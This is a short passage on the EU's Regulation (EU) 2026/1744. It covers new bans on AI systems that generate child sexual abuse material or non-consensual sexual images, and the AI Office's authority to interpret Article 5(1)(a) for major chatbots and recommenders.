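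The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It added bans, which took effect on 2 December, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over providers of most systems built on their own general-purpose models, and over providers of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office will therefore have to decide what "otherwise" means in Article 5(1)(a) when it assesses many of the most widely used chatbots and recommenders.
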